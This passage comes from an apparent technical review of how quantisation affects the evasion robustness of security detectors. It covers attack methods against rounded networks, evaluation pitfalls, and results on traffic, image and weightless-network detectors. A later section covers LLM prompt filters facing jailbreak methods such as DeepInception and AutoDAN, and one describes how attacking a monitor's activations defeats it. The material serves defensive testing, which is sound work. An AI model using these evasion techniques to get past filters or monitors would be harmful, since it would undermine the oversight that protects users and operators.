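| 8 bits | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.155 |
| 16 bits | 36.7% | 0.0% | 0.112 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled every version almost every time, so the evidence for resistance is that it needed larger changes at low precision. The average distance between original and altered inputs was 40% greater at 8 bits than at full precision, but no different at 16 bits. This would be expected if coarse rounding absorbs small changes. On MNIST, the attack also succeeded less often against the 8-bit network, which kept 19.0% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the full-precision network.

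The results in the FGSM column are harder to attribute to rounding, because the quantised networks with more bits did better. A 16-bit network rounds very little, yet it had three times the accuracy of the full-precision one. Shrestha and Grossmann trained every version from scratch, and their quantisation method clips each activation to between 0 and 1, so differences in training or clipping may matter more than the number of bits. They attribute the FGSM result to gradient masking.

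Shrestha and Grossmann argue that larger changes are a form of resilience because people can spot the altered images more easily. That argument has some force for deepfakes but little for malware or network traffic, where nobody compares the altered input with an earlier version.

Their test covers direct attacks on networks that were trained with simulated rounding and kept their first and last layers in full precision. It does not cover models converted to INT8 after training, or integer arithmetic on a real device. They did not use PGD, and they tested whether attacks transfer between models in a companion study, where they found that transfer was generally poor.

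Their Boundary attack also ran for only 12 steps on CIFAR-10. On the 8-bit network it ended at an average distance of 2.90, about 19 times the Carlini-Wagner distance. A gap that large means the Boundary distances reflect the attack's progress more than the distance to the nearest evading image. On the 1-bit MNIST network, though, the images were still visibly distorted after 1,000 steps, so more steps do not always close the gap.

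### Decide what the attacker can do

To test whether INT8 made a detector easier or harder to evade, a defender first has to define the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise testers to write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also note that, for malware, only missed attacks may matter. In that case, the test alters only malicious inputs, though it still needs benign ones to set the threshold.

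The test should assume that the attacker knows the detector is quantised and how. The defender has the full-precision model and should use it in the test, even if it is kept secret from outsiders. A surrogate model built from queries to the detector can be used to estimate separately what an outsider could do.

The attacker's abilities are harder to define for files and traffic than for images. Carlini and colleagues think that a model which fails against small numerical changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This inference is less reliable for a detector that reads computed features, because the feature vectors that evade it may not match any real file. Where possible, the tester should alter real files, packets or prompts, check that each one is still harmful, and discard those that aren't. The tester must allow the same edits against the original and quantised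 detectors.

### Give both versions the same false-positive rate

A detector that raises more alarms on everything will also raise more alarms on altered attacks. Suppose a test has 1,000 benign inputs and 100 malicious ones, and PGD has already lowered each malicious score as far as the budget allows. The full-precision detector raises an alarm when a score is above 0.50. In the INT8 version, rounding has added exactly 0.10 to every score.

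| Version | Threshold | False alarms out of 1,000 | Altered attacks caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.50 | 10 | 40 |
| INT8, old threshold | 0.50 | 50 | 60 |
| INT8, new threshold | 0.60 | 10 | 40 |

The two versions rank all the inputs in the same order, so they catch the same attacks when both thresholds are set for a 1% false-positive rate. At the old threshold, the INT8 version catches 20 more attacks, but the full-precision detector would catch the same 60 if the defender lowered its threshold to 0.40.

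*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) includes both false positives and misses in its bound on a detector's total error, so a detector that flags everything cannot count as robust. Adding the two rates is not enough for this comparison, however, because the INT8 version at the old threshold still looks better. In the example, its 5% false positives and 40% misses total 45%, while the full-precision detector's 1% and 60% total 61%.

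The defender should set both thresholds before running any attacks. Decision-based attacks search for the threshold, and many others stop as soon as the input passes. If the defender raises the threshold afterwards, the test will miss inputs that could have passed the new threshold with a smaller change.

The results should give the detection rate under attack as well as the drop from the rate on unaltered inputs. Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of the weights from one of their brain-signal networks, which lowered its accuracy to 25.96%, close to guessing among four classes. PGD lowered it by less than 2 points more, to 24.01%. Rehman and Shafique treat the network as a failed compression, since its accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

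### Attack both versions and exchange the inputs

The defender then attacks each version directly, with the same budget and the same number of steps. If a neural detector's gradients are available, FGSM is a quick first check and PGD is the main attack. Before anyone trusts a direct attack, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, further steps should make little difference, and a large enough budget should let almost every sample evade detection. Rehman and Shafique varied the number of steps in a pilot and found the same accuracy, 37.36%, after 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD.

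Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on an image network with binary weights and activations, starting from a random point near each image. Accuracy was 78.01% with one start and 59.26% with 20, while the full-precision network had almost no accuracy left after one start. The large drop between 1 and 20 starts suggests that the attack had not yet found all the evading images. Passing one check isn't enough to show that an attack is reliable. Another network with binary weights and activations passed one of their checks because a larger budget made the attack stronger, but extra steps didn't, and attacks from a full-precision network worked better than direct ones.

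After the direct attacks, the defender gives the inputs made on the full-precision detector to the INT8 version, and the reverse. Rehman and Shafique compare the two kinds of attack with a ratio they call transfer efficiency:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

Each A is the tested model's accuracy, on unaltered inputs, on inputs from the other model, and on inputs made directly on it. A detector's detection rates can take the place of the accuracies. A value of 1 means that the transferred attack did as much damage as the direct one. For inputs that went from full precision to INT8, Rehman and Shafique found

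(57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994

Costa and Pinto's figures for Square give a very different result:

(87.5 − 29.9) / (87.5 − 82.3) = 11.1

An attack built on the tested model should normally be the stronger of the two. A ratio well above 1 is therefore a sign that the direct attack missed many evading inputs, and the defender should not report its result as evidence of robustness. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if both attacks did substantial damage, because two failed attacks can also give a ratio near 1.

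Direct attacks are still necessary because the stronger attack may differ between number formats. When Costa and Pinto used Square on the 16-bit model, the direct attack left 16.4% and the transferred one 37.4%, for a ratio of 0.71.

Transferred inputs should score well past the first model's threshold. If an attack normally stops at the first success, the tester can set a margin, for example by requiring a score of 0.40 when the threshold is 0.50. Without this margin, small rounding differences may undo the evasion, as they probably did with DeepFool.

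### Use an approximate gradient

If rounding hides the gradient, the tester can simulate the INT8 model in floating point and attack it with the straight-through estimator. Costa and Pinto did not do this, arguing that the format used by their microcontroller software rules out gradient estimates of this kind. The format gives each layer its own split between whole and fractional bits. A simulation can use a different step size for each layer, so the format should not rule out the attack, although matching the software exactly may take work.

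The tester must then run the altered inputs through the real INT8 detector, on its own processor. Rehman and Shafique found little difference between simulation and device. Under PGD, their main network kept 27.58% accuracy in simulation and 27.78% on the device, with one training run instead of the usual three. But a detector whose sums saturate could behave quite differently from its simulation.

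Large raw scores, which can also make the gradient vanish, need another correction. Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the raw scores by a small positive number β before turning them into probabilities:

p = softmax(β · z)

Multiplying the raw scores by a positive constant β leaves their order, and so the predicted label, unchanged. For a malicious file with a raw score of 20, β = 0.1 lowers the score to 2 and raises the gradient's factor 1 − p from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.12. Gupta and Ajanthan report that PGD then succeeded almost every time on their binary networks, including those that had looked robust. If a detector has a single raw score, the tester can get the same benefit by lowering that score directly, without calculating a loss.

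This check is also worthwhile for weight-only quantisation. One of Gupta and Ajanthan's networks had binary weights and full-precision activations, and it still kept 38.49% accuracy under ordinary PGD with 20 starts.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* also suggests expectation over transformation, which averages an attack over many random variations of the input or model. For fixed rounding, this helps only in combination with another method, because if the exact gradient is zero at every variation, the average is zero too. The tester has to average approximate gradients instead, or differences in score over steps large enough to change the rounded values.

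### Run attacks that need no gradient

Rounding can affect score-based attacks even though they don't use the model's gradient directly. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 from small differences in score and found that 70.2% of the entries were zero at full precision, 72.7% at 16 bits and 88.2% at INT8. A defender can make the same count for the full-precision and INT8 versions of a detector. If the INT8 version has many more zeros, the attack needs to make larger changes to the input when estimating the gradient.

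Square does not estimate a gradient, so its failure on the INT8 model may have a slightly different cause. It keeps a change only when the score improves. If the software returns probabilities in steps of 1/256, a fall from 0.9990 to 0.9985 does not show, and the attack rejects a change that would have helped. Giving the attack the raw scores before the final rounding would test this explanation. The attack might also do better if it accepted changes that leave the score the same.

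Decision-based attacks are a useful check on other attacks. Their main weakness is that they can need thousands of queries for each input, and an attack that stops early can make a weak detector look robust. On the person-detection task, the Boundary attack left the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's full-precision model unchanged at 91.3%. AutoAttack lowered the same model to 1.3%, so the Boundary attack had failed. Huckelberry and colleagues nevertheless cite the Boundary result as evidence that two-class boundaries defeat decision-based attacks. Running each attack first on an undefended full-precision detector that other attacks can evade will expose most such failures.

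Every attack also needs the same budget. In the Boundary attack's images for the INT8 CIFAR-10 model, the largest change to a pixel value was 0.08 on average, more than five times Square's budget of 0.015. Many of those images would count as failures under Square's budget. For malware or traffic, where the budget is a set of permitted edits, every attack must be allowed the same edits.

Costa and Pinto chose attack settings that reduced the full-precision model's accuracy to about chance or below, then used the same settings on the quantised versions. This applies equal effort to both versions but tunes the attack only to the full-precision one. Carlini and colleagues warn that standard settings may fail against a new defence even when the attack is strong. A fairer test tunes each attack separately for each version, with the same total number of steps or queries for both.

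### Count the inputs that resist every attack

An attacker needs only one successful version of a malicious input. *MEAD* (2022) therefore tests programs that look for altered images by counting an image as detected only if the program detects every successful attack on it. The same rule works for a quantised detector.

Suppose the detector flags ten malicious inputs before any attack. Direct PGD then gets inputs 1 and 2 past it, attacks transferred from the full-precision model get 2, 3 and 4 past it, and a decision-based attack gets 5 past it. The detection rates against the three attacks are 80%, 70% and 90%, averaging 80%. But five of the ten inputs evade detection under at least one attack, so the worst-case detection rate is 50%. Even the lowest separate rate overstates the detector's resistance by 20 points. A malicious input that passes unaltered counts as a miss from the start.

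Adding attacks can lower the worst-case rate but never raise it, so the comparison is fair only if the tester uses the same set of attacks on both versions. The simplest solution is to collect the altered inputs made on either version and run them all through both. The resulting rate is still an upper limit on robustness, because another attack might succeed where all of these failed.

Since both versions face the same malicious inputs, the defender can compare them input by input. Suppose the INT8 detector resists every attack on 430 of 1,000 inputs and the full-precision detector on 420. If attacks succeed against only the full-precision version on 60 inputs and against only the INT8 version on 50, the difference of 10 could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about √110, or 10.5. If the counts are 12 and 2 instead, the difference is still 10 but its standard error is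 only about 3.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

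## What has been measured on security detectors

Few studies have attacked a quantised security detector directly. In the most favourable result, an INT8 traffic detector kept 97.50% accuracy under PGD. In the least favourable, detectors with binary inputs let through more than 85% of altered attacks on one dataset. Determining whether quantisation made evasion easier or harder requires comparing each figure with a full-precision model's result under the same attack.

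### An INT8 traffic detector under PGD

In *Quantized Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT* (2026), Ullah, Wu and colleagues converted a small convolutional network into FP32, FP16 (16-bit floating point) and INT8 versions in TensorFlow Lite. Their reference hardware was the ARM Cortex-M4, a processor for small devices. The INT8 version was 99.10% accurate on unaltered traffic and 97.50% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3.

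These headline figures omit the FP32 model's accuracy under PGD, which would show how strong the attack was. If FP32 also kept about 97%, either the attack was weak or the network is hard to fool in any format. If FP32 fell to 10%, rounding made a difference, and the defender would have to find out whether rounding removed the evading inputs or only the gradient PGD uses to find them.

The PGD inputs were probably generated on the original network and then tested on the INT8 version, because a converted TensorFlow Lite file normally provides no gradients. Gradient masking in the INT8 version could not have weakened such a transfer attack. But Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack images did almost as much damage to their INT8 image classifier as to the original. A loss of only 1.6 points from a transfer attack would therefore be surprising, unless PGD had also done little to the FP32 traffic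 detector.

How large a change the budget allows depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose packet lengths run from 0 to 1,500 bytes. If the detector rescales them to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 450 bytes. If it instead divides them by their standard deviation of, say, 200 bytes, the same budget allows only 60 bytes. It would be so surprising for an undefended network to withstand the larger change that a tester would suspect that the attack was faulty.

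A detector can also have high accuracy under attack and still miss a large share of the attacks. In a test with 1,000 flows, an accuracy of 97.50% means 25 errors. If only 50 of the flows are malicious, up to half of them could have evaded the detector, but if 950 are malicious, at most 2.6% did. A defender would also need to know whether the altered features could belong to real traffic.

Ullah and colleagues estimate that INT8 cuts the time per verdict from 0.995 ms to 0.083 ms, a factor of 12, and the energy per verdict from 0.1135 mJ to 0.0083 mJ. Dividing energy by time gives an average power of 114 mW for FP32 and 100 mW for INT8. Nearly all of the energy saving therefore follows from the estimated time saving, so it is not separate evidence that INT8 is faster.

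Integer arithmetic alone is unlikely to give a twelvefold speedup. The Cortex-M4 can multiply two pairs of 16-bit integers in one instruction, which might double the speed, but the rest would have to come from better software or faster access to memory. On a Raspberry Pi, Panopoulos and colleagues measured speedups of only 1.25 and 1.43 times for small convolutional networks. The reduction in size, from 58.02 KB to 25.72 KB, is easier to explain because it fits a model with about 43 KB of FP32 weights and 15 KB of other data that quantisation does not change.

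### Detectors that store patterns instead of weights

Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, studied detectors that do no multiplication. A weightless neural network turns each input into bits and looks them up in memory, so it can run on small network devices.

The conversion uses a thermometer code, which compares each feature with several thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the value reaches and a 0 for each it doesn't. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a value of 0.7 becomes 1110. The network then divides the bits into groups called tuples, using a fixed pseudo-random arrangement. Each class, such as "normal" or "malicious", has its own memory for every tuple. During training, the network marks in that memory the bit patterns that appear in the tuple for examples of that class. To classify a new input,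 it counts how many tuples contain a marked pattern for each class and picks the class with the highest count.

The study covers three designs. Standard WiSARD stores the marks exactly. Bloom WiSARD stores them in Bloom filters, compact tables that sometimes report an unseen pattern as seen. BTHOWeN also uses Bloom filters, but it ignores rare patterns and normally places its thresholds close together where the training data are dense.

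A change to the input has no effect unless some feature crosses a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues turn this into a bound. For an input x and a budget ε, they count the thresholds within reach:

H = the number of thresholds τ with |x_j − τ| ≤ ε, over all features j

At most H bits can change. For example, if two features have values 0.34 and 0.74, and the budget is 0.07, then of the four thresholds above, the first feature can reach only 0.4 and the second can reach only 0.8, so H is 2. If H is 0, no attack within the budget can change the verdict.

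For Standard WiSARD, a further step gives a guarantee even when some bits can change. Let q be the number of tuples that contain at least one of those bits, and let Δ be the winning class's lead over its nearest rival. Each changed tuple can take one vote from the winner and give one to the rival, so the verdict is safe if

Δ > 2q

Suppose "malicious" gets 44 votes and "normal" gets 25, a lead of 19. If the attacker can affect 9 tuples, the lead can shrink by at most 18, so the detector still reports "malicious". With 10 tuples, that result is no longer guaranteed, although an attack may still fail.

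The guarantee is probably hard to achieve with large tuples, because a single exposed bit exposes the whole tuple. If an attacker can change a share p of the bits and each tuple reads n of them, the share of exposed tuples is roughly

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the study's tests on handwritten digits, the version with one bit per pixel exposes an average of 2.9% of pixels at a budget of 0.15. Each tuple reads 48 bits, so about 76% of the tuples (38 of 50) are exposed. The winning class would need a lead of more than 76 votes, but there are only 50 votes. With tuples of 5 bits, about 14% would be exposed, and a lead of 28% of the votes would be enough. Coutinho and colleagues do not report how many inputs their certificate covers, and it does not extend to the two designs with Bloom filters.

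### Tests on digits show what finer codes cost

Coutinho and colleagues tested the designs on the MNIST digits before testing them on traffic. They varied only the number of bits per pixel in Standard WiSARD, so differences in the results come from the pixel encoding.

Their main attack, simulated annealing, uses the votes for each class as scores. It picks a pixel at random and moves it just across a neighbouring threshold. It keeps every move that reduces the correct class's lead and some that do not, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, may not exceed 3. They also trained an ordinary neural network as a surrogate and transferred attacks from it, changing each pixel by at most 0.15.

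| Bits per pixel | Simulated annealing succeeds | Transferred PGD succeeds | Transferred BIM succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 4.18% | 8.69% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 8.22% | 13.57% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 17.12% | 30.99% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 30.80% | 35.66% |

The annealing figures cover those of the 200 images that the network classified correctly. The transfer figures are shares of the altered images that had already fooled the surrogate.

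Finer codes made evasion much easier, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. This seems to conflict with the pattern in which coarsely rounded networks appear robust to weak attacks but fail under stronger ones. However, the coarse version here also did better against the strongest attack, so its advantage is probably partly real. The protection is still small, since that attack succeeded on 60% of images.

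A tester who ran only the transfer attacks would have judged the 1-bit version far more favourably. The two types of budget explain much of the gap. The transfer attacks can change each pixel by at most 0.15, which cannot take a black pixel across a threshold at 0.5, whereas annealing can make large changes to a few pixels. Moving one black pixel to 0.5 uses 0.25 of annealing's squared budget of 9, so the attack can flip 36 of them. Attackers who alter network traffic often have this kind of freedom, because they can change packet sizes or timings a great deal but cannot control other features.

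Threshold placement affected accuracy even without a deliberate attack. BTHOWeN normally spaces its thresholds by the mean and spread of each feature. For a feature with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, all four thresholds lie between about 0.758 and 0.842, so a rise from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the code from 0000 to 1111. With this spacing, random noise of 0.1 per pixel cut BTHOWeN's accuracy on digits from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and all other settings unchanged, it scored 94.16% without noise and 94.33% with it.

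### Evasion and false alarms on traffic

For traffic, Coutinho and colleagues tested Standard and Bloom WiSARD on three public datasets, with numerical features rescaled from 0 to 1. They applied FGSM from a surrogate model with a budget of 0.3, random noise of 0.3 per feature, and random noise with a total size of 3. On a vector with 100 features, a total size of 3 is also about 0.3 per feature.

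The table gives results for separating normal from malicious traffic. Each figure averages the three perturbations and many configurations, with 1 to 32 bits per feature and tuples of 5 to 20 bits. The accuracies on unaltered traffic were calculated by adding the reported drop to the accuracy on altered traffic.

| Dataset | Design | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Altered attacks classified as normal |
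|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Standard | 100.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Bot-IoT | Bloom | 100.0% | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| CICIDS | Standard | 93.7% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| CICIDS | Bloom | 89.8% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Standard | 79.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Bloom | 75.7% | 48.5% | 43.3% |

The CICIDS results show that accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to evasion. Standard WiSARD was still 84.2% accurate when it missed 85.2% of the altered attacks. This is possible only if at most 18.6% of the flows were malicious, so a program that never raised an alarm would be at least 81.4% accurate. When Bloom WiSARD also had to identify the type of attack, its average accuracy on CICIDS rose from 59.5% to 77.3% under perturbation, even though it classified 87.6% of the attacks as normal.

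Bot-IoT has the opposite imbalance. *Hybrid intrusion detection in IoT devices* (Noor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy in which only 107 of about 697,000 records are normal. A detector that flagged every record in that copy would be 99.98% accurate, so a low evasion rate on Bot-IoT may partly reflect a tendency to raise alarms.

A false-alarm rate for each dataset would help to settle this, but Coutinho and colleagues give only averages over all the datasets and tasks.

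| Design | Perturbation | Malicious classified as normal | Normal classified as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FGSM from a surrogate | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| Standard | Random, total size 3 | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Standard | Random, 0.3 per feature | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Bloom | FGSM from a surrogate | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Bloom | Random, total size 3 | 36.8% | 54.6% |
| Bloom | Random, 0.3 per feature | 35.6% | 50.8% |

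Under FGSM, Standard WiSARD raised an alarm on 52.1% of malicious flows and 55.2% of normal ones, so its alarms no longer distinguished malicious flows from normal ones. But the false-alarm figures apply to normal traffic that the test also altered, and an attacker trying to evade the detector has no reason to alter other people's traffic. The figures are relevant to an attacker who wants to overwhelm the operator with false alarms.

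The test is a poor estimate of real evasion for three reasons. The study gives no evasion or false-alarm rates for unaltered traffic, so the detectors may have missed some of the attacks even without the alterations. Its averages over 56 Standard and 224 Bloom configurations mix good detectors with ones that nobody would deploy. The altered feature vectors need not correspond to possible traffic, as Coutinho and colleagues acknowledge when they call the experiments classifier-level stress tests.

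The last problem may have made the detectors look worse than they are. A TCP flow has a 1 for TCP and a 0 for UDP. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can change these values to 0.7 and 0.3, which changes their four-threshold codes from 1111 and 0000 to 1110 and 1000. No real flow produces those codes, so training cannot have marked them, and tuples that read the changed bits may stop voting for any class.

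In another respect the test was too gentle, because Coutinho and colleagues did not run simulated annealing on traffic, although it was by far the most effective attack on digits. A better experiment would apply it only to fields that an attacker controls, recompute the features that depend on them, and report the evasion rate before and after. They propose this restriction for future work.

### Why these results do not carry over to INT8

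INT8 conversion starts with a trained full-precision network and is meant to preserve its outputs. A weightless network is trained on inputs already converted to bits, so it has no full-precision original for comparison.

Small changes to a feature tend to have small effects in an INT8 network, but can have no effect or a large one in a weightless network. An INT8 feature that runs from 0 to 1 has steps of about 0.004, and moving by one step changes each sum in the next layer by one step times a weight. In a weightless network, crossing a threshold sends the lookup to another place in memory, where the answer may be the opposite of the previous one, whether the feature moved by 0.001 or by 0.3.

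Of the detectors described earlier, O'Cuill and colleagues' network-card detector is the most similar, with one-bit inputs and lookup tables. Coutinho and colleagues' count of thresholds within reach should apply to its inputs, but their certificate should not apply to the detector, because its tables hold the outputs of trained neurons and it does not decide by counting votes. An engineer could use the count to find flows whose features lie close to a threshold and test those for evasion first.

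### A detector of adversarial images at one bit

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a detector made of a small neural network attached to an inner layer of an image classifier. It uses the activations at that layer to detect images altered to fool the classifier. To choose the layer, Sterneck and colleagues compared activations for original and altered images and looked for a layer where the difference was large.

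One study quantised the classifier (a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10), the detector, or both, and compared the results with a 16-bit baseline. The test used activations from 10,000 unaltered images and 10,000 images attacked with PGD, using seven steps of size 0.007 and a perturbation limit of 0.125.

Rounding only the detector left its AUC at 1.0 down to 1 bit. Rounding only the classifier lowered the detector's AUC by 0.001 at 6 bits and by much more at 5 bits and below. Rounding both gave the same pattern as rounding the classifier alone, so the loss came from rounding the classifier's activations. The classifier's own accuracy began to fall below 12 bits. Sterneck and colleagues therefore chose 12 bits for the classifier and 1 bit for the detector, which they estimate uses 17% less energy for arithmetic than the 16-bit version.

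An AUC of 1.0 means that every attacked image scored higher than every unaltered one. When the two groups are this far apart, even very coarse rounding may leave them separate, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases. It also does not show that an alarm threshold would stay valid. In another of their tests, a detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.999 against a weak PGD attack but an accuracy of only 50.4% at a threshold of 0.5. The attacked images scored higher than the unaltered ones, but almost all were still below 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would have raised the detection rate above 99%.

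The PGD attack in the bit-width experiment apparently targeted only the classifier. Sterneck and colleagues also tested the unquantised system against a stronger attacker who knew about the detector and altered the activations it read. With the same settings of seven steps and a budget of 0.125, this attack reduced the ResNet18 detector's AUC to 0.002, meaning the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than the unaltered ones. Training the detector on such attacks raised its AUC to 0.999. They do not report either result for the quantised versions, so the perfect score at 1 bit is evidence only about attackers who ignore the detector.

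An outsider also couldn't carry out that stronger attack, because someone who submits an image can change its pixels but not the activations inside the system. A more realistic test would search for one set of pixel changes that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low, then repeat the search at each bit-width.

The experiment still shows that a monitor that reads another model's activations can fail when an engineer quantises that model, even if the monitor itself is unchanged. The engineer has to retest the two together and may need to retrain the monitor on the quantised model's activations.

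### Prompt filters and danger signals in language models

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) look for a comparable internal signal in chat models. Before the model writes its first word, they estimate which words its internal state favours at each layer and count those related to refusal, risk and illegality. They then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmless prompts also contain alarming words, so vocabulary alone should not separate the two groups.

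They applied the method to six models in BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format), INT8 and INT4, using 313 forbidden requests, and report that the effects differed substantively between formats. The comparison is well suited to studying quantisation because it tests whether the same model still separates dangerous from harmless prompts after rounding. But it measures recognition of a fixed set of prompts, and nobody searched for wording that would suppress the signal. The models are also chat models with an internal signal rather than separate filters with an alarm threshold.

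In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) tested a separate filter against jailbreaks. The filter is a language model with 15 million parameters, trained to decide whether a chat model should answer a prompt. It runs on a phone and takes about 135 ms per prompt. The researchers sent harmful requests to seven quantised chat models with and without the filter, either directly or through one of two jailbreak methods. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, and AutoDAN searches for natural-looking text that gets a model to comply.

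The filter stopped every DeepInception prompt and on average removed at least 87% of the unsafe responses. Its average accuracy on the harmful prompts was 94%. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so these figures don't measure the filter's false-alarm rate. On Nakka and colleagues' own dataset of prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, the filter was 97.75% accurate.

The study quantises the models that the filter protects. Nakka and colleagues do not compare the filter before and after quantisation, so the study cannot show how quantisation affects it. Both jailbreak methods were also designed to fool chat models. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for a prompt that both gets past it and makes the chat model comply, which is a harder test for the defender.

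Orel12 carefully compared edge-guard's INT8 and full-precision scores, but only on prompts that nobody had altered to evade it. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a compact guard model with 4-bit weights, would be a good candidate for an evasion test alongside a higher-precision version.

### Results on unaltered inputs only

The reported figures cover ordinary test data for several other detectors, including the INT8 botnet detector of Wasswa and colleagues, the decision trees of Khan and colleagues and the deepfake detectors in *DeFakeQ*. A small loss of accuracy on such data does not imply a small loss under attack, as Lin and colleagues showed with a 5-bit image network.

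The word "quantised" in a title can also be misleading, because it may refer to a detector's output rather than to storing its weights in fewer bits. Noor and colleagues combine Kitsune, an existing anomaly detector, with what they call a quantised autoencoder. Kitsune learns to reproduce normal traffic and gives a high score to traffic it reproduces badly. The quantised autoencoder then sorts these scores into levels such as normal, suspicious and malicious.

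Noor and colleagues' quantised autoencoder was 88.7% accurate on Bot-IoT, compared with 84.2% for Kitsune alone. Their abstract mentions adversarial training, but they report results only for unaltered traffic. They balanced the classes by copying the 107 normal records until they had 348,396, or about 3,256 copies of each. If copies of the same record were in both the training and the test data, the test would partly measure how well the detector had memorised them.

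For malware, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested evasion and Joyce and colleagues measured detection, but neither study compares a quantised classifier with its original. A defender could make this comparison by running the same malware, edited but still working, through both versions. A phishing filter could be tested the same way, using pages whose wording, address or layout has been edited but which still lead the victim to hand over a password.

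The table lists the tests under attack first, followed by the detectors with results on unaltered inputs only.

| Detector | What was rounded | Attack and result | Needed to judge the effect of quantisation on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector (Ullah and colleagues) | Network converted to INT8 | PGD, budget 0.3: 97.50% accuracy | FP32 under the same attack, the source and scale of the attack, the evasion rate, valid traffic |
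| Weightless traffic detectors (Coutinho and colleagues) | Inputs turned into bits before training | FGSM from a surrogate and random noise: on average 6.6% to 86.7% of attacks pass, depending on dataset and design | A comparable full-precision detector, evasion rates before the attack, valid traffic, a stronger attack |
| Detector of adversarial images (Sterneck and colleagues) | Detector, classifier or both, down to 1 bit | PGD on the classifier: AUC stays at 1.0 with a 1-bit detector, and falls with a classifier below 6 bits | An attack on both parts at each bit-width, a fixed false-positive rate |
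| LiteLMGuard prompt filter (Nakka and colleagues) | The chat models behind the filter | Two jailbreak methods: at least 87% fewer unsafe responses on average | The filter before and after quantisation, attacks aimed at the filter |
| Danger signal in chat models (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Chat models in INT8 and INT4 | Fixed forbidden requests, no search for evasion | Prompts written to suppress the signal |
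| Kitsune with severity levels (Noor and colleagues) | Anomaly scores | Unaltered traffic only | A low-precision version of the model, any evasion attack |
| Botnet detector with decision trees (Khan and colleagues) | Feature values sorted into bins | Unaltered traffic only | Valid changes to traffic, tested on both versions |
| Deepfake detectors (*DeFakeQ*) | Networks with mixed bit-widths | Unaltered test images only | White-box and transfer attacks on both versions |

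## Training a quantised detector to resist evasion

Most of the models in the tests above learned only from unaltered inputs, and strong attacks fooled nearly all of them. Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model harder to fool. The training program attacks the model while it learns and trains it on the altered inputs. As a formula, it looks for the weights w that give

min over w of (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

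Here N is the number of training inputs and f_w(x) is the model's output for x. The attacker maximises the loss by choosing the most damaging change δ within the budget ε, and the defender chooses the weights w that minimise the loss after that change. Suppose a small change to a piece of malware raises its loss from 0.1 to 3. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.1 and barely adjusts the weights, whereas adversarial training uses the loss of 3 and adjusts them strongly.

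Finding the true maximum loss is usually too hard, so training uses the loss that PGD reaches. If PGD works badly during training, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Training a security detector requires the maximum only for malicious inputs.

An engineer can train a detector to resist evasion before, during or after quantisation. The first option is to train a robust full-precision model and then quantise it. The second is to include evasion attacks in quantisation-aware training. The third is to quantise an ordinary model and then fine-tune it briefly on inputs altered to evade detection.

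### The loop with attacks and rounding together

For a security detector, adversarial training during quantisation-aware training would go as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of labelled inputs and rounds its full-precision copy of the weights to the grid.
2. It moves each malicious input to a random point within the budget and runs PGD against the rounded model, with the weights held fixed and the straight-through estimator supplying the gradient.
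3. It runs the altered malicious inputs and the unaltered benign ones through the rounded model and calculates the loss.
4. It calculates the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, again with the estimator, and updates the full-precision copy.
5. After the last batch, it rounds the weights for good and exports the integer model. The engineer then sets a new alarm threshold on the target processor.

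The estimator's mismatch with real rounding can spoil both the update and the attack. *StableQAT* replaces the estimator with a smoother gradient, derived from a Fourier analysis of the rounding function, and reports steadier training at 2 to 4 bits. The smoother gradient might also strengthen the attack in step 2, but this would need testing.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per input needs eight backward passes per batch, seven for the attack and one for the update, whereas ordinary training needs one.

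### Ordinary retraining removes robustness

Some studies found that fewer bits make a model more robust, and others found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether the studies used robust training, and at which stage.

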